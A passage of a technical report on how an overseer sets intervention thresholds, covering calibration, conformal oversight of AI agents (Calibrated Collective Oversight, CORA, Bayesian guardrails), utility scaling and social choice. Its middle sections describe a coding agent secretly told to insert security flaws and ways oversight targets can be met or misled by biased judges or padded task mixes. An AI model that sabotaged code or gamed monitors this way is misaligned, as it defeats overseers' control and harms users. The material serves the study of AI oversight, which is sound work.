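Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, and this changes the predicted risk at which an overseer with a known threshold should act. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) ask whether to treat a patient with a predicted risk of 0.04 when treatment is worthwhile above 0.05. If the prediction is too low, withholding treatment could be a serious mistake, and if it is too high, treating would be a minor one. They propose using the cut-off that minimises the largest possible regret, given a limit on how inaccurate the predictions can be.

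Suppose the overseer is sure of hypothesis A, whose threshold is 0.1, and has a forecast of 0.08 that could be off by up to 0.15. The true probability is then between 0 and 0.23. As in the previous section, regret is the distance between the true probability and the threshold, so it is at most 0.10 for intervening and 0.13 for not intervening. The overseer should therefore intervene, even though the forecast is below the threshold.

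The asymmetry arises because a probability cannot be negative, so a low forecast has more room to be too low than too high. If errors can be as large as e, Rothblum and Yona show that the best cut-off is

- 0 if t is below e/2
- 2t − e if t is between e/2 and e
- t if t is between e and 1 − e.

The pattern reverses for high thresholds. With e = 0.15, the cut-off falls from 0.1 to 0.05 under A and stays at 0.5 under B. If the limit applies only to the average error, the cut-off moves further, because individual forecasts could have much larger errors.

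Rothblum and Yona tried this on a model that predicts death within six months of a traumatic brain injury, using data on 2,159 patients. The model was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients who had been short of oxygen. At some thresholds, using it for that group was worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Adjusting the cut-off for an average error of up to 0.2 effectively removed this harm. But with plenty of training data, allowing for errors that large sacrificed a lot of benefit. The correction therefore requires a realistic estimate of the error. It also requires t, so the overseer must settle the preferences first.

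### Adjusting caution after each outcome

A target failure rate seems to remove the need for t as well. Overman and Bayati build on conformal decision theory, a method that Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024. It requires a dial that makes decisions more or less cautious, and a loss between 0 and 1 that the overseer observes after each step. The update is

new caution = old caution + step size × (loss − target).

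With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 0.05, a step with a loss of 1 raises caution by 0.095, and a safe step lowers it by 0.005. One loss therefore cancels out 19 safe steps, and caution stays level when one step in 20 goes wrong. The ratio of M to C at a threshold of 0.05 is also 19, but the 19 here is the ratio of safe steps to losses and doesn't measure how bad either error is.

Overman and Bayati's own method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, applies this dial to AI agents. The agent gives each possible action a utility score, and several weaker models, called reviewers here, score the actions too. One action is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty for any other action is the total difference between the reviewers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline:

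penalty = sum over reviewers of |score of the action − score of the baseline|.

The system picks the action with the highest value of utility − caution × penalty. Suppose an action has a utility of 8 and a penalty of 6, and the baseline has a utility of 5 and no penalty. The system takes the action if caution is below 0.5 and the baseline otherwise. The reviewers do not have to agree on what is best, but an action they all consider much better than the baseline is penalised as heavily as one they consider much worse, because the penalty does not depend on the direction of the difference.

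The guarantee holds only if the decisions are "eventually safe", meaning that beyond some level of caution, losses average no more than a safe level over a fixed number of steps. Overman and Bayati meet this condition by assuming that the baseline never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above zero, so enough caution always leads to the baseline. If the reviewers gave a harmful action the same score as the baseline, no amount of caution would block it.

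The proof is short. Caution can rise only after losses, and losses stop once it reaches the safe level, so it can never get more than one step size above that level. This limits how far total losses can exceed the target:

average loss ≤ target + [(safe level − starting level)/step size + 1] / number of steps.

If the target failure rate is 0.05, caution starts at 0, and the safe level is 1, the limit is 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

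Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled ethical violations such as deception, betrayal and stealing. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the five reviewers were copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each assigned a topic such as honesty or fairness. These are the averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Policy | Violation rate | Reward in the game |
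|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates are close to the targets. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess over the 5% target to the short runs, which is consistent with the formula. A 15% target reduced violations by about two-fifths with no apparent loss of reward, although rewards varied a lot between runs.

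Meeting the target reduced performance more in the second experiment, in which a coding agent had secret instructions to insert a security flaw in about half of 300 tasks. With a target of 5%, flawed code got through in 5.0% of tasks, but the agent solved only 14.3% of them. It solved 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% when the system always chose the baseline. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a solved task is worth compared with a security flaw, and the target does not account for this.

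The definition of a loss also reflects a preference. In the games, the loss was the number of violations in the chosen action minus the number in the least bad action available. A lie and a theft therefore counted the same, and two small violations counted more than one serious one. Someone who thinks betrayal is ten times as bad as petty theft would have needed a different loss, and the system would have learned to block different actions.

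The result also depends on who reports the losses. Overman and Bayati show that delays and random errors matter less over time, but systematic errors continue to matter. If a judge consistently misses half of the violations, the method will hold recorded violations to 5% while the true rate is 10%. They also say that a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, for which even one loss may be too many.

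### Fixing the cut-off in advance

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets its risk cut-off before deployment instead of adjusting it after each outcome. It is designed for AI agents that operate a phone, where a wrong tap can send money or share private photos. One model gives each proposed action a risk score. The system carries out actions that score below the cut-off and passes the rest to a second model, which recommends asking the user, reconsidering or giving up.

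To set the cut-off, Feng and colleagues use n past actions labelled harmful or harmless. They choose the highest cut-off for which

(number of harmful actions carried out + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target.

With 999 labelled actions and a target of 1%, the cut-off can let through at most nine harmful ones. The calculation counts the next, unseen action as a possible tenth out of 1,000. The guarantee assumes that future actions resemble the labelled ones. This is a stronger assumption than Overman and Bayati need, but the system doesn't have to cause harm to learn.

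The formula divides by all proposed actions, including the ones the system blocks. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% target as ensuring that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but that is a different rate. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the system carries out 100, of which 10 are harmful. Those 10 harmful actions are 1% of the proposals, so the system meets its target, but they are 10% of the actions it carried out.

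The failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. On 150 tasks built around possible harm, CORA's harm rate was 4.37%. When Feng and colleagues added 150 harmless tasks with equal weight, the rate fell to 2.19%, although the system was no safer on the first 150. A developer could therefore meet a target by adding harmless tasks.

Other researchers in this field explicitly ask for the user's utility function. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider people who want a level of utility they can count on with, say, 90% probability. Given the utility function and the 10% tolerance for failure, their method builds a "prediction set", a list of outcomes that contains the true one at least 90% of the time, and picks the action with the best worst-case result within the set. They prove that this is optimal for such people.

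The choice of tolerance can determine whether the rule favours intervention. In a single case with p = 0.3 and a tolerance of 10%, the set has to include both harm and no harm. If a timely intervention prevents all the harm, the largest possible loss is C from intervening and M from not intervening. The rule therefore favours intervention whenever M is larger than C, whether it is twice as large or a thousand times. With a tolerance of 35%, the set can leave out harm, and the rule then favours leaving the process alone whatever M is. The guarantee is an average over many cases, so the set for one case may differ. Hypotheses A and B differ on how much worse a missed harm is, but the rule hardly uses that information when there are only two outcomes.

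An average guarantee can also hold when one of the actions is dangerous. Suppose a hospital gives 900 patients a drug, which goes badly for 5% of them, and operates on 100, with bad results for 40%. The overall failure rate is 8.5%, within a 10% tolerance. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action, among the cases in which it is taken. An overseer would then need a separate guarantee for the cases it leaves alone, which would deal with the problem of CORA's denominator. The method is more cautious as a result, and may give up an action that is excellent for a few people because it cannot certify that action. It still takes the utility function as given.

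### Limits on the probability of harm

A guardrail can limit the probability of harm for each action instead of the rate over many actions, which makes it more like an ordinary threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a guardrail for an AI system that is uncertain how the world works. The system gives each theory of the world a probability based on the data so far. Among the theories that are still plausible, the guardrail finds the one that predicts the highest probability of harm, and it blocks the action if that probability is above a limit.

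A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a chosen share of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. The guardrail uses the highest prediction of harm among the plausible theories. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and predict harm with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. A guardrail with a limit of 0.2 would allow the action if it used the average prediction, 0.092. With a plausibility share of 0.1, the third theory just qualifies, so the guardrail blocks the action. Raising the share to 0.2 excludes that theory, so the highest remaining prediction is 0.1 and the guardrail allows the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the share is small enough and the true theory was on the list from the start, then with high probability the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's estimate.

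In a simulated test of this approach, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds and "died" if a reward was too high. With a small plausibility share, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large share, the agent died often. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many deaths when the limit was 0.1, because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of dying by the end. People who set a limit for single actions therefore need to know how many actions the agent will take.

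The 2024 guardrail takes both the limit and the meaning of "harm" as given. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a successor paper, covers the meaning of harm in more detail. Designers describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the predictor can retain several interpretations of it, so that the guardrail can act cautiously if one of them is alarming. The researchers call the choice of harmful event a normative decision that people should make, which they do not try to settle. Their approach does not need a perfect description, because the description affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not the predictor's training.

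Keeping several readings of harm open is useful, but applying a single limit to all of them can block a step that is acceptable under every reading. Take the two readings from the section on imprecise preferences, where A counts only permanent injuries and has a threshold of 0.1, and B counts all injuries and has a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a step has a 0.05 chance of a permanent injury and a 0.4 chance of any injury. Both probabilities are below their thresholds, so the step is acceptable under either reading. A guardrail that compares the higher probability with a single limit of 0.3 would still block it, because that limit is too strict for B's milder definition of harm. Each reading needs its own limit, and setting that limit requires a view on how bad that kind of harm is.

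The 2026 design also measures risk differently, withholding an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with not answering. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 20% to 33%. The limit therefore treats the two rises alike, although the second adds over a hundred times as much expected harm. This may suit the paper's purpose, which is to rule out predictors that steer towards disaster, but it is not a substitute for comparing C and M.

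### What a target does to individual cases

Under a target failure rate, the decision to intervene on a step can depend on the other steps in the workload, whereas under a fixed threshold it depends only on that step's probability of harm, p. Suppose the target is 0.05 harms per step and intervention always prevents harm. In one workload, 10% of steps have p = 0.4 and the rest have p = 0.02. Allowing every step gives 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058 harms per step, which is over the target, so some steps require intervention. In a second workload, only 1% of steps have p = 0.4 and the rest still have p = 0.02. Allowing every step then gives about 0.024 harms per step, which meets the target without any intervention.

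| Share of steps with p = 0.4 | Harm rate if all go ahead | To meet the target | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.058 | Stop a fifth of the risky steps | Stop every risky step | Stop none |
| 1% | 0.024 | Stop none | Stop every risky step | Stop none |

Each risky step has the same stakes in both workloads. Stakeholders who hold A would want to stop every risky step in both, and those who hold B would want to stop none. The decision depends on how many safe steps the workload contains only because of the target failure rate.

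A target can even conflict with preferences that everyone shares. If every step has p = 0.06, the overseer has to stop one in six to reach 0.05, although under both A and B it should stop none. If 5% of steps have p = 0.9 and the rest are harmless, the failure rate is already 0.045, so the overseer need not stop any, although under both hypotheses it should stop every step at 0.9. The threshold band was wide, but it settled cases like these.

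The choices of target, loss definition and baseline therefore still depend on preferences. For their guarantee, Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline causes no loss, so a needless intervention never counts as a failure. Any harm it does shows up only in the agent's utility scores, which may not match what stakeholders care about. A hospital that postponed every doubtful operation could have a failure rate of zero by this measure while its patients got worse on the waiting list.

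A target makes more sense if harms become worse as they accumulate. A delivery company might compensate for five damaged parcels in every hundred but lose its main customer at six. The cost of a missed harm then depends on how many others there have been, so M isn't fixed, and a cap on the rate better matches what the company wants. A cap is also easy to audit, and people who would never agree on a ratio of M to C may still agree on a maximum number of accidents.

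If all harms matter equally, an overseer can derive a target failure rate from a threshold. Under A, stopping every risky step leaves 0.018 harms per step in the first workload and 0.020 in the second, so a target of about 0.02 would roughly suit both. Under B, it leaves 0.058 and 0.024, so an overseer who believed B would have to change the target whenever the mix of cases changed, even if the stakeholders' preferences stayed the same.

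## Comparing strength of preference across hypotheses and people

Each preference hypothesis fixes only the ratio of M to C. The ratios don't show whether a needless intervention would be as bad under A as under B, or ten times as bad. The overseer must therefore choose a utility scale before averaging, minimax regret, or any other rule that trades losses under one hypothesis against losses under the other can produce a threshold.

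The example has mostly used the convention that C + M = 1. An overseer could just as easily set C to 1 under both hypotheses, or set M to 1. With equal weights on A and B, the three conventions give these thresholds.

| Convention | C and M under A | C and M under B | Averaging | Minimax regret | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 1 and 9 | 1 and 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.10 |
| M = 1 | 0.11 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.50 |
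| C + M = 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.357 |

In the first row, the average C is 1 and the average M is 5, so averaging gives a threshold of 1/6, or 0.167. For minimax regret, intervening has a regret of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p under B, and not intervening has a regret of 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1 under A. These are equal at p = 2/12, which is also 0.167. The two rules give the same threshold in every row because, with equal weights, the average losses from intervening and not intervening are equal exactly when these two regrets are equal. The worst-case rule compares the largest loss from intervening, 1 − p, with the largest loss from not intervening, 9p, and these are equal at p = 0.10.

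The stakeholders are the same in every row, but at a forecast of 0.3, an overseer who averages should intervene if C is 1, leave the process alone if M is 1, and may do either if C + M = 1.

A general formula shows how far the choice of scale can move the result. Let S be the value of C + M under a hypothesis and w its weight. The regret from a wrong choice is S times the distance between p and that hypothesis's threshold, so the averaged threshold is

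t = (w_A × S_A × 0.1 + w_B × S_B × 0.5) / (w_A × S_A + w_B × S_B).

An analyst's choice of S_A and S_B can put t anywhere in the threshold band from 0.1 to 0.5, but not outside it. This choice does not move the ends of the band, because comparing two options under a single hypothesis requires only the ratio of M to C. E-admissibility and maximality therefore need no common scale, but they permit both options inside the band.

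One rule from the section on averaging, by Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues, gives a definite answer without a common unit. It minimises the largest percentage increase over the best achievable loss, and doubling all the losses leaves a percentage unchanged. In the example, the rule gives a threshold of 0.25 in every row, as if a missed harm were three times as bad as a needless intervention. Three is the geometric mean of 9 and 1. But percentages depend on where zero loss is set, so adding a fixed loss that the overseer cannot affect, such as the factory noise that made worst-case loss misleading, would change this threshold too.

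### Weights and scales are interchangeable

In the formula above, a hypothesis's weight matters only through its product with S, so doubling S under A has the same effect as doubling the odds that A is true. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) defines a hypothesis's "loudness" as this product of weight and scale, adjusted so that the loudnesses of all the hypotheses add up to 1. The note considers an advanced AI system that is told to do what people would want if they had thought for longer, and is unsure what that is.

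If C is fixed at 1, S is 10 under A and 2 under B, so equal weights give A a loudness of 10/12, or 83%. An overseer who fixes C at 1 and thinks the hypotheses equally likely therefore makes the same decisions as one who fixes C + M at 1 and is 83% sure of A. If the first overseer fixed M at 1 instead, the second would have to be 36% sure of A to make the same decisions. Equal weights are not a neutral starting point, because their effect on the decision depends on the choice of scale.

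Evidence can help set the weights on the hypotheses. Fallenstein and Stiennon accept that people have intuitions about how probable a hypothesis is, but find it much less clear that people have intuitions about how strong preferences are under one hypothesis compared with another. The comparison is hardest when the overseer is learning someone else's preferences from their behaviour. Behaviour can reveal only how the person ranks gambles, and that ranking would be the same if every utility were twice as large.

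Standard questions have the same limitation. In Boutilier's elicitation model, the program asks whether a user prefers an outcome to a gamble between the best outcome, with utility 1, and the worst, with utility 0. The answers show where the outcome lies between the two, but not whether the distance from worst to best is larger under one possible utility function than under another. An overseer could therefore ask many such questions and still not know which row of the table to use.

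In 2003, Boutilier used the basic axioms of decision theory to examine when averaging over utility functions makes sense, because the resulting decisions depend on how each function is represented. According to a footnote in the earlier elicitation paper, averaging requires certain "calibration assumptions", and readers uneasy about this can treat utility as expected monetary value. For the overseer's problem, one pair of outcomes whose difference in value is the same under every hypothesis is enough, because that difference can serve as the unit.

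Money can supply such a pair. Suppose a stakeholder would pay $1,000 to avoid a needless shutdown whichever hypothesis is true. Avoiding a missed harm is then worth $9,000 to them under A and $1,000 under B, so C = 1 is the right convention. If avoiding a missed harm is instead worth $9,000 to them under both hypotheses, avoiding a needless shutdown is worth $1,000 under A and $9,000 under B, so M = 1 is right. Asking about thresholds would get the same answers in both situations, but asking about money could distinguish them. This works best for a single stakeholder, whose wealth is the same whichever hypothesis is true. It works less well for comparing people, because richer people would offer more for the same relief.

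### Averaging net benefit over thresholds

Decision curves avoid the scale problem as long as analysts compare models at one threshold at a time. The problem returns when they summarise a whole curve by the area under it, weighting each threshold by the share of patients who hold it. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) point out in *The continuous net benefit* that this area measures average benefit only if catching a true case is worth the same to every patient. Patients' thresholds would then differ only because needless treatment harms some more than others. That is unlikely, because the benefit of treatment can vary too. Statins, for example, work less well in some groups.

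They show that measuring benefit in units of false positives instead can reverse the ranking of two models. The running example shows why. With M fixed at 1, as usual, intervening in every case at a forecast of 0.3 scored 0.22 at A's threshold and −0.40 at B's. The average is −0.09, which is worse than never intervening. With C fixed at 1, the formula becomes

true-positive rate × (1 − t)/t − false-positive rate.

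The scores are now 2.0 and −0.4, which average 0.8, so always intervening looks much better than never intervening. At each threshold separately, both versions of the formula favour the same policy.

Knowing how thresholds are distributed is therefore not enough to judge a model's value. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine a population split equally between two groups, one with a threshold of 10% and the other 11%. Neither a diagnosis nor a false alarm matters much to the first group, but both are matters of life and death for the second. Although the thresholds are nearly identical, a sensible measure of the model's value would depend almost entirely on how well the model serves the second group.

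They solve this by giving each threshold an "importance", MC/(M + C) in this report's notation, and multiplying it by the share of people who have that threshold. Importance is high only if both errors matter. In their example of heart disease prevention, treating someone who needs it adds 5 to 15 years of healthy life, and treating someone who doesn't takes away 0.1 to 1. The smaller number dominates the formula, so importance depends mainly on how harmful needless treatment is.

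Choosing a model by its Brier score, a familiar measure of accuracy, implicitly adopts one of the conventions in the table, C + M = 1. Under that convention, if every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally common, a threshold's importance is t(1 − t). Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues prove that comparing models with these weights gives the same result as comparing their Brier scores. The Brier score therefore gives the most importance to thresholds near 0.5, which few clinical decisions have.

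### Scales for comparing moral theories

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act under normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about value itself. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, note that the most popular rule, maximising expected value across moral theories, requires comparable units. This means we must know whether an improvement is larger according to one theory than according to another. The rule does not require comparable levels, so we need not know whether an outcome is better according to one theory than according to another.

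They add that such comparisons are easier to justify when the theories are of the same type and differ only in a parameter, such as how strongly to oppose inequality. A and B might be like this. If both concern the same factory, agree on what a day's shutdown costs, and disagree only about how much an injury matters, C = 1 is a natural choice. But if A forbids risking injury to workers because it violates their rights, while B adds up gains and losses, the two share no obvious unit. Fallenstein and Stiennon cite William MacAskill's argument that intuition supports comparisons in many cases, but doubt that it always does.

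A statistical convention might help when intuition gives no guidance. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* studies scales that equalise some feature of each theory's values. The customary scale, which Braziunas and Boutilier also describe for individual users, gives the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also defines a scale that equalises the distance between the best outcome and the average one. The paper on statistical normalisation instead argues for equalising the variance, on the grounds that this most plausibly gives every theory an "equal say".

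We can apply these scales to the running example by assuming that timely intervention prevents all the harm. The four possible outcomes then have losses of 0, 0, C and M, and each counts equally in the average and the variance.

| What the scale equalises | Equivalent convention | Averaged threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from best to worst | M = 1 | 0.36 |
| Distance from best to average | C + M = 1 | 0.30 |
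| Variance | None of the three | 0.34 |

None of them gives 0.167, the result of fixing C. Each also depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose an analyst adds a disaster that neither option could cause, and that is twice as bad as a missed harm under A and equally bad under B. With the distance from best to worst outcome fixed, M under A falls from 1 to 0.5, and the averaged threshold rises from 0.36 to 0.41. The overseer becomes less willing to prevent the original harm because an irrelevant one is even worse under A.

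*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a search with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill for a principled scale, and says that in a certain sense the search failed. It also reports that, for any method that scales utilities and chooses an outcome nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, either irrelevant options can affect the choice or a single utility function dictates it.

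The overseer might try to do without a scale, for instance by always following the more likely hypothesis. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this can lead to a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite series. Suppose the weight on A is 51% when 100 cases arrive, each with a forecast of 0.12. The overseer follows A and intervenes. A new survey then lowers the weight on A to 49%, and another 100 cases arrive, each with a forecast of 0.48. The overseer now follows B and does nothing.

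| | Needless interventions | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier hypothesis each time | 88 | 48 |
| Do the opposite each time | 52 | 12 |

Averaging would have led to the better policy under any of the three conventions in the first table. Gustafsson extends the objection to other methods that avoid comparing theories, including equal variance. In the example, the overseer would make the same mistake by rescaling the two options in each new case so that they always differ by the same amount under A and B. A fixed scale, even an arbitrary one, is safer here than one that changes with every decision.

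### One undecided stakeholder and many who disagree

So far the weights have expressed how likely each hypothesis is to be true of the stakeholders. They could also be shares of a population, with half the stakeholders holding A and half holding B. The calculation is the same, so at a forecast of 0.3 with C + M = 1, intervention has an average regret of 0.10 in both situations.

But the average means different things for one stakeholder and for many. If there is one stakeholder, intervening gives them a 50% chance of a regret of 0.20. If there are 100 stakeholders, 50 of them are certain to have that regret, so that the other 50 can avoid it. A person may reasonably accept a risk for a possible gain to themselves, but that doesn't show that one person should bear a loss for another's gain.

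The two problems also differ in what an overseer can learn. Fallenstein and Stiennon observe that an agent unsure of its goals can gather more information about them, while no information would show which side of a divided society is "right". For a single stakeholder, a good survey might raise the weight on A to 95%, making B nearly irrelevant. But if a survey finds that 5% of people hold B, those people will still be harmed by needless interventions, and they have a claim to fair treatment that an unlikely hypothesis does not.

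A lottery can be fair between people, but fairness gives a single undecided person no reason to use one. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, distinguishes treating people equally before a lottery from treating them equally after it. Democracies usually aim for the second, as when people with the same income pay the same tax, but Americans also accept the first in draft lotteries, random tax audits and random calls for jury service. An overseer who can make only one decision for everyone could therefore toss a coin between A and B to give each side an equal chance, though half the people would still get the outcome they opposed.

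The best-known argument for adding up people's preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and so do the preferences that guide society. Suppose also that society follows the Pareto principle, under which it prefers one option to another if everyone does. As Dietrich and Jabarian explain, Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

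U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

The theorem guarantees that such weights exist but doesn't determine them. As with loudness, doubling one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves every decision unchanged. In his second argument, Harsanyi interprets the weights as probabilities. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes, and chooses by expected utility. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but thought that people in this position should make the worst outcome as good as possible, so their dispute resembles the one between minimising average loss and minimising worst-case loss.

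Equal chances still don't make the utilities comparable. According to the paper on statistical normalisation, Alice's and Bob's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that her preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as his for beer over vodka. Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951, writing that adding different people's utilities "seems to make no sense", although Manski notes that Arrow was willing to reason from the utilitarians' viewpoint in 1978. Manski also quotes the economists Fleurbaey and Maniquet, who call the choice of a utility measure "always strongly value laden". Someone who sets C to 1 for every stakeholder is deciding that a needless intervention counts equally whoever bears it. Others could reject this on moral grounds even if they agreed about everyone's preferences.

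### Unanimity and majority voting

An overseer might avoid comparing people by acting only when everyone agrees, but if people also disagree about the facts, their agreement may depend on a mistake. Suppose the people who hold A think p is 0.2, and those who hold B think it is 0.6. Each group's forecast is above its own threshold, so everyone wants intervention. But if p is really 0.2, it is below B's threshold, so by their own standards the people who hold B are wrong to want intervention.

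*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) adapts the Pareto principle to imprecise beliefs by counting only preferences that are robust to the imprecision. If the people who hold B would accept any forecast from 0.4 to 0.8, their support for intervention is not robust, because the range includes their threshold of 0.5. The apparent unanimity then doesn't oblige society to intervene. Society cannot always satisfy this principle, so the paper also offers a restricted version that always gives some guidance, though less.

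*Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes a stricter test, due to Brunnermeier and colleagues, as a special case of this framework. The planner ranks one policy above another only if it is better under every plausible belief, including mixtures of people's beliefs. In the example, this covers every forecast from 0.2 to 0.6. With groups of equal size and C + M = 1, intervention gives the lower total loss when the forecast is above 0.30 and the higher total loss when it is below, so the test leaves the two options unranked. The test guards against agreement that rests on mistaken beliefs, but it often gives no answer. If everyone accepts p = 0.3 and disagrees only about values, they have no unanimous preference to which either principle could apply.

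Majority voting gives an answer without a common scale, because each person compares the two options only by their own standards. Each stakeholder votes to intervene if p is above their threshold, so a majority favours intervention when p is above the median threshold. With five people whose thresholds are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the median is 0.2. At a forecast of 0.3, intervention wins by three votes to two.

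The vote doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose 51 people out of 100 hold B and 49 hold A. The median threshold is 0.5, so the overseer leaves the process alone at a probability of 0.3. If C is 1 for everyone, the average loss is 1.48, compared with 0.70 from intervening. If M is 1 for everyone, the average loss is 0.30, compared with 0.40 from intervening, and the majority made the better choice. Whether the vote led to the worse choice therefore depends on how losses are scaled across people, and voting was supposed to avoid having to choose that scale. The median threshold would also drop from 0.5 to 0.1 if two people switched from B to A, while an averaged threshold would barely change.

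*Optimal Social Choice Functions* measures the possible loss of welfare by "distortion", which is the welfare of the best option divided by the welfare of the chosen option, in the worst case consistent with how people rank the options. If each person's utility can be anything from 0 to 1, majority voting between two options has no upper limit on its distortion. In a 51 to 49 vote, the majority might value their preferred option at almost nothing while the minority value theirs at 1, with everyone valuing the other option at zero. Limiting the distortion therefore requires an assumption about how strongly people prefer their options.

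### Exaggeration as a game

Asking people how strong their preferences are gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two groups of equal size hold A and B, and the overseer averages the ratios they report. If the people who hold A report a ratio of 49 instead of 9, the threshold implied by their ratio falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

| Convention | Honest reports | A's group reports 49 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.167 | 0.038 |
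| M = 1 | 0.357 | 0.338 |
| C + M = 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Exaggeration has the largest effect when C is 1, because M has no upper limit. When C + M = 1, the lowest threshold A's group can report is 0, which would bring the average down to 0.25 but may still be enough to change the decision. At a forecast of 0.3, even reporting 10 instead of 9 would break the tie in favour of intervention.

The people who hold B can respond. Suppose C + M = 1, the members of each group act together, and each group wants the overseer's threshold to be as close as possible to its own. If A's group reports 0, B's group does best by reporting 1, because the average is then 0.5, the threshold it wants. A's group wants a lower average but cannot report anything below 0. Neither group can do better by changing its report, so this is an equilibrium.

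If C is set to 1 instead, the advantage switches to A's group. The lowest M that B's group can report is 0, meaning that a missed harm doesn't matter. A's group responds with M = 18, which makes the average M 9 and the threshold 0.1. If M is set to 1, B's group wins again, because it can report as large a C as it likes while A's group can't go below zero. The equilibrium threshold is therefore one group's ideal in every case, and the overseer determines which group wins by choosing the scale. If both groups reported honestly, each scale would produce some kind of compromise.

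A rule without weights is easier to manipulate. Minimax regret depends only on the lowest and highest thresholds reported, so with C + M = 1, one person out of 100 could move the result from 0.30 to 0.26 by falsely reporting a ratio of 49. If the overseer averaged the 100 thresholds, the same false report would move the result by less than 0.001.

People have no reason to exaggerate when the median sets the threshold. In the group of five, the person with a threshold of 0.05 gains nothing by reporting 0.001, because the median stays at 0.2. Someone with a threshold of 0.5 could change the median only by reporting less than 0.2, which would move it further from what they want. This is consistent with *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which reports that no method of its kind is immune to lying unless one utility function alone determines the result, because voting doesn't add up utilities.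 Voting also works better for thresholds because everyone likes the overseer's threshold less the further it moves from their own in either direction.

If the overseer wants to take intensity into account, the procedure must ensure that people don't gain by exaggerating. In *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, Hyafil and Boutilier (2004) design such procedures for cases where the designer knows only which preferences people might have. Each participant takes the others' strategies as given, without knowing their preferences, and chooses the report that minimises their own largest possible regret. They reach a minimax-regret equilibrium when nobody can reduce that regret by changing strategy. Hyafil and Boutilier prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium if participants may randomise.

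The designer then looks for the mechanism that minimizes the largest possible regret in total welfare. Honest reporting must be an equilibrium, and nobody may end up worse off than if they had refused to take part. Stakeholders who cannot name an exact number could report a range instead, such as a ratio of M to C between 5 and 10, although Hyafil and Boutilier's experiments cover only full reports.

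In one of these experiments, an arbitrator decides what happens to a painting in a divorce. The arbitrator can give it to the husband, the wife, or a museum, or can burn it. Each spouse cares about it either a little or a lot.

| | Gets the painting | Other spouse gets it | Museum | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a little | 2 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Cares a lot | 100 | 0 | 50 | −10 |

Without payments, the best mechanism sometimes requires the arbitrator to burn the painting. If both spouses say they care a little, each has a 50% chance of getting it. If only the husband says he cares a lot, he has a 73% chance of getting it and his wife has a 23% chance, and the arbitrator burns it 4.5% of the time.

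The risk that the painting will be burned deters the spouses from exaggerating how much they care about it. Suppose both care only a little. If the husband tells the truth, his expected utility is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If he exaggerates, it is 0.73 × 2 − 0.045 × 10, which is also about 1, so he gains nothing by lying. A spouse who does care a lot will accept a small risk of burning for a much better chance of getting the painting. The mechanism's largest regret is 27.7, which occurs when one spouse cares a lot and the other a little. Giving the painting to the spouse who cares a lot would produce a total utility of 100, but the mechanism produces about 72.

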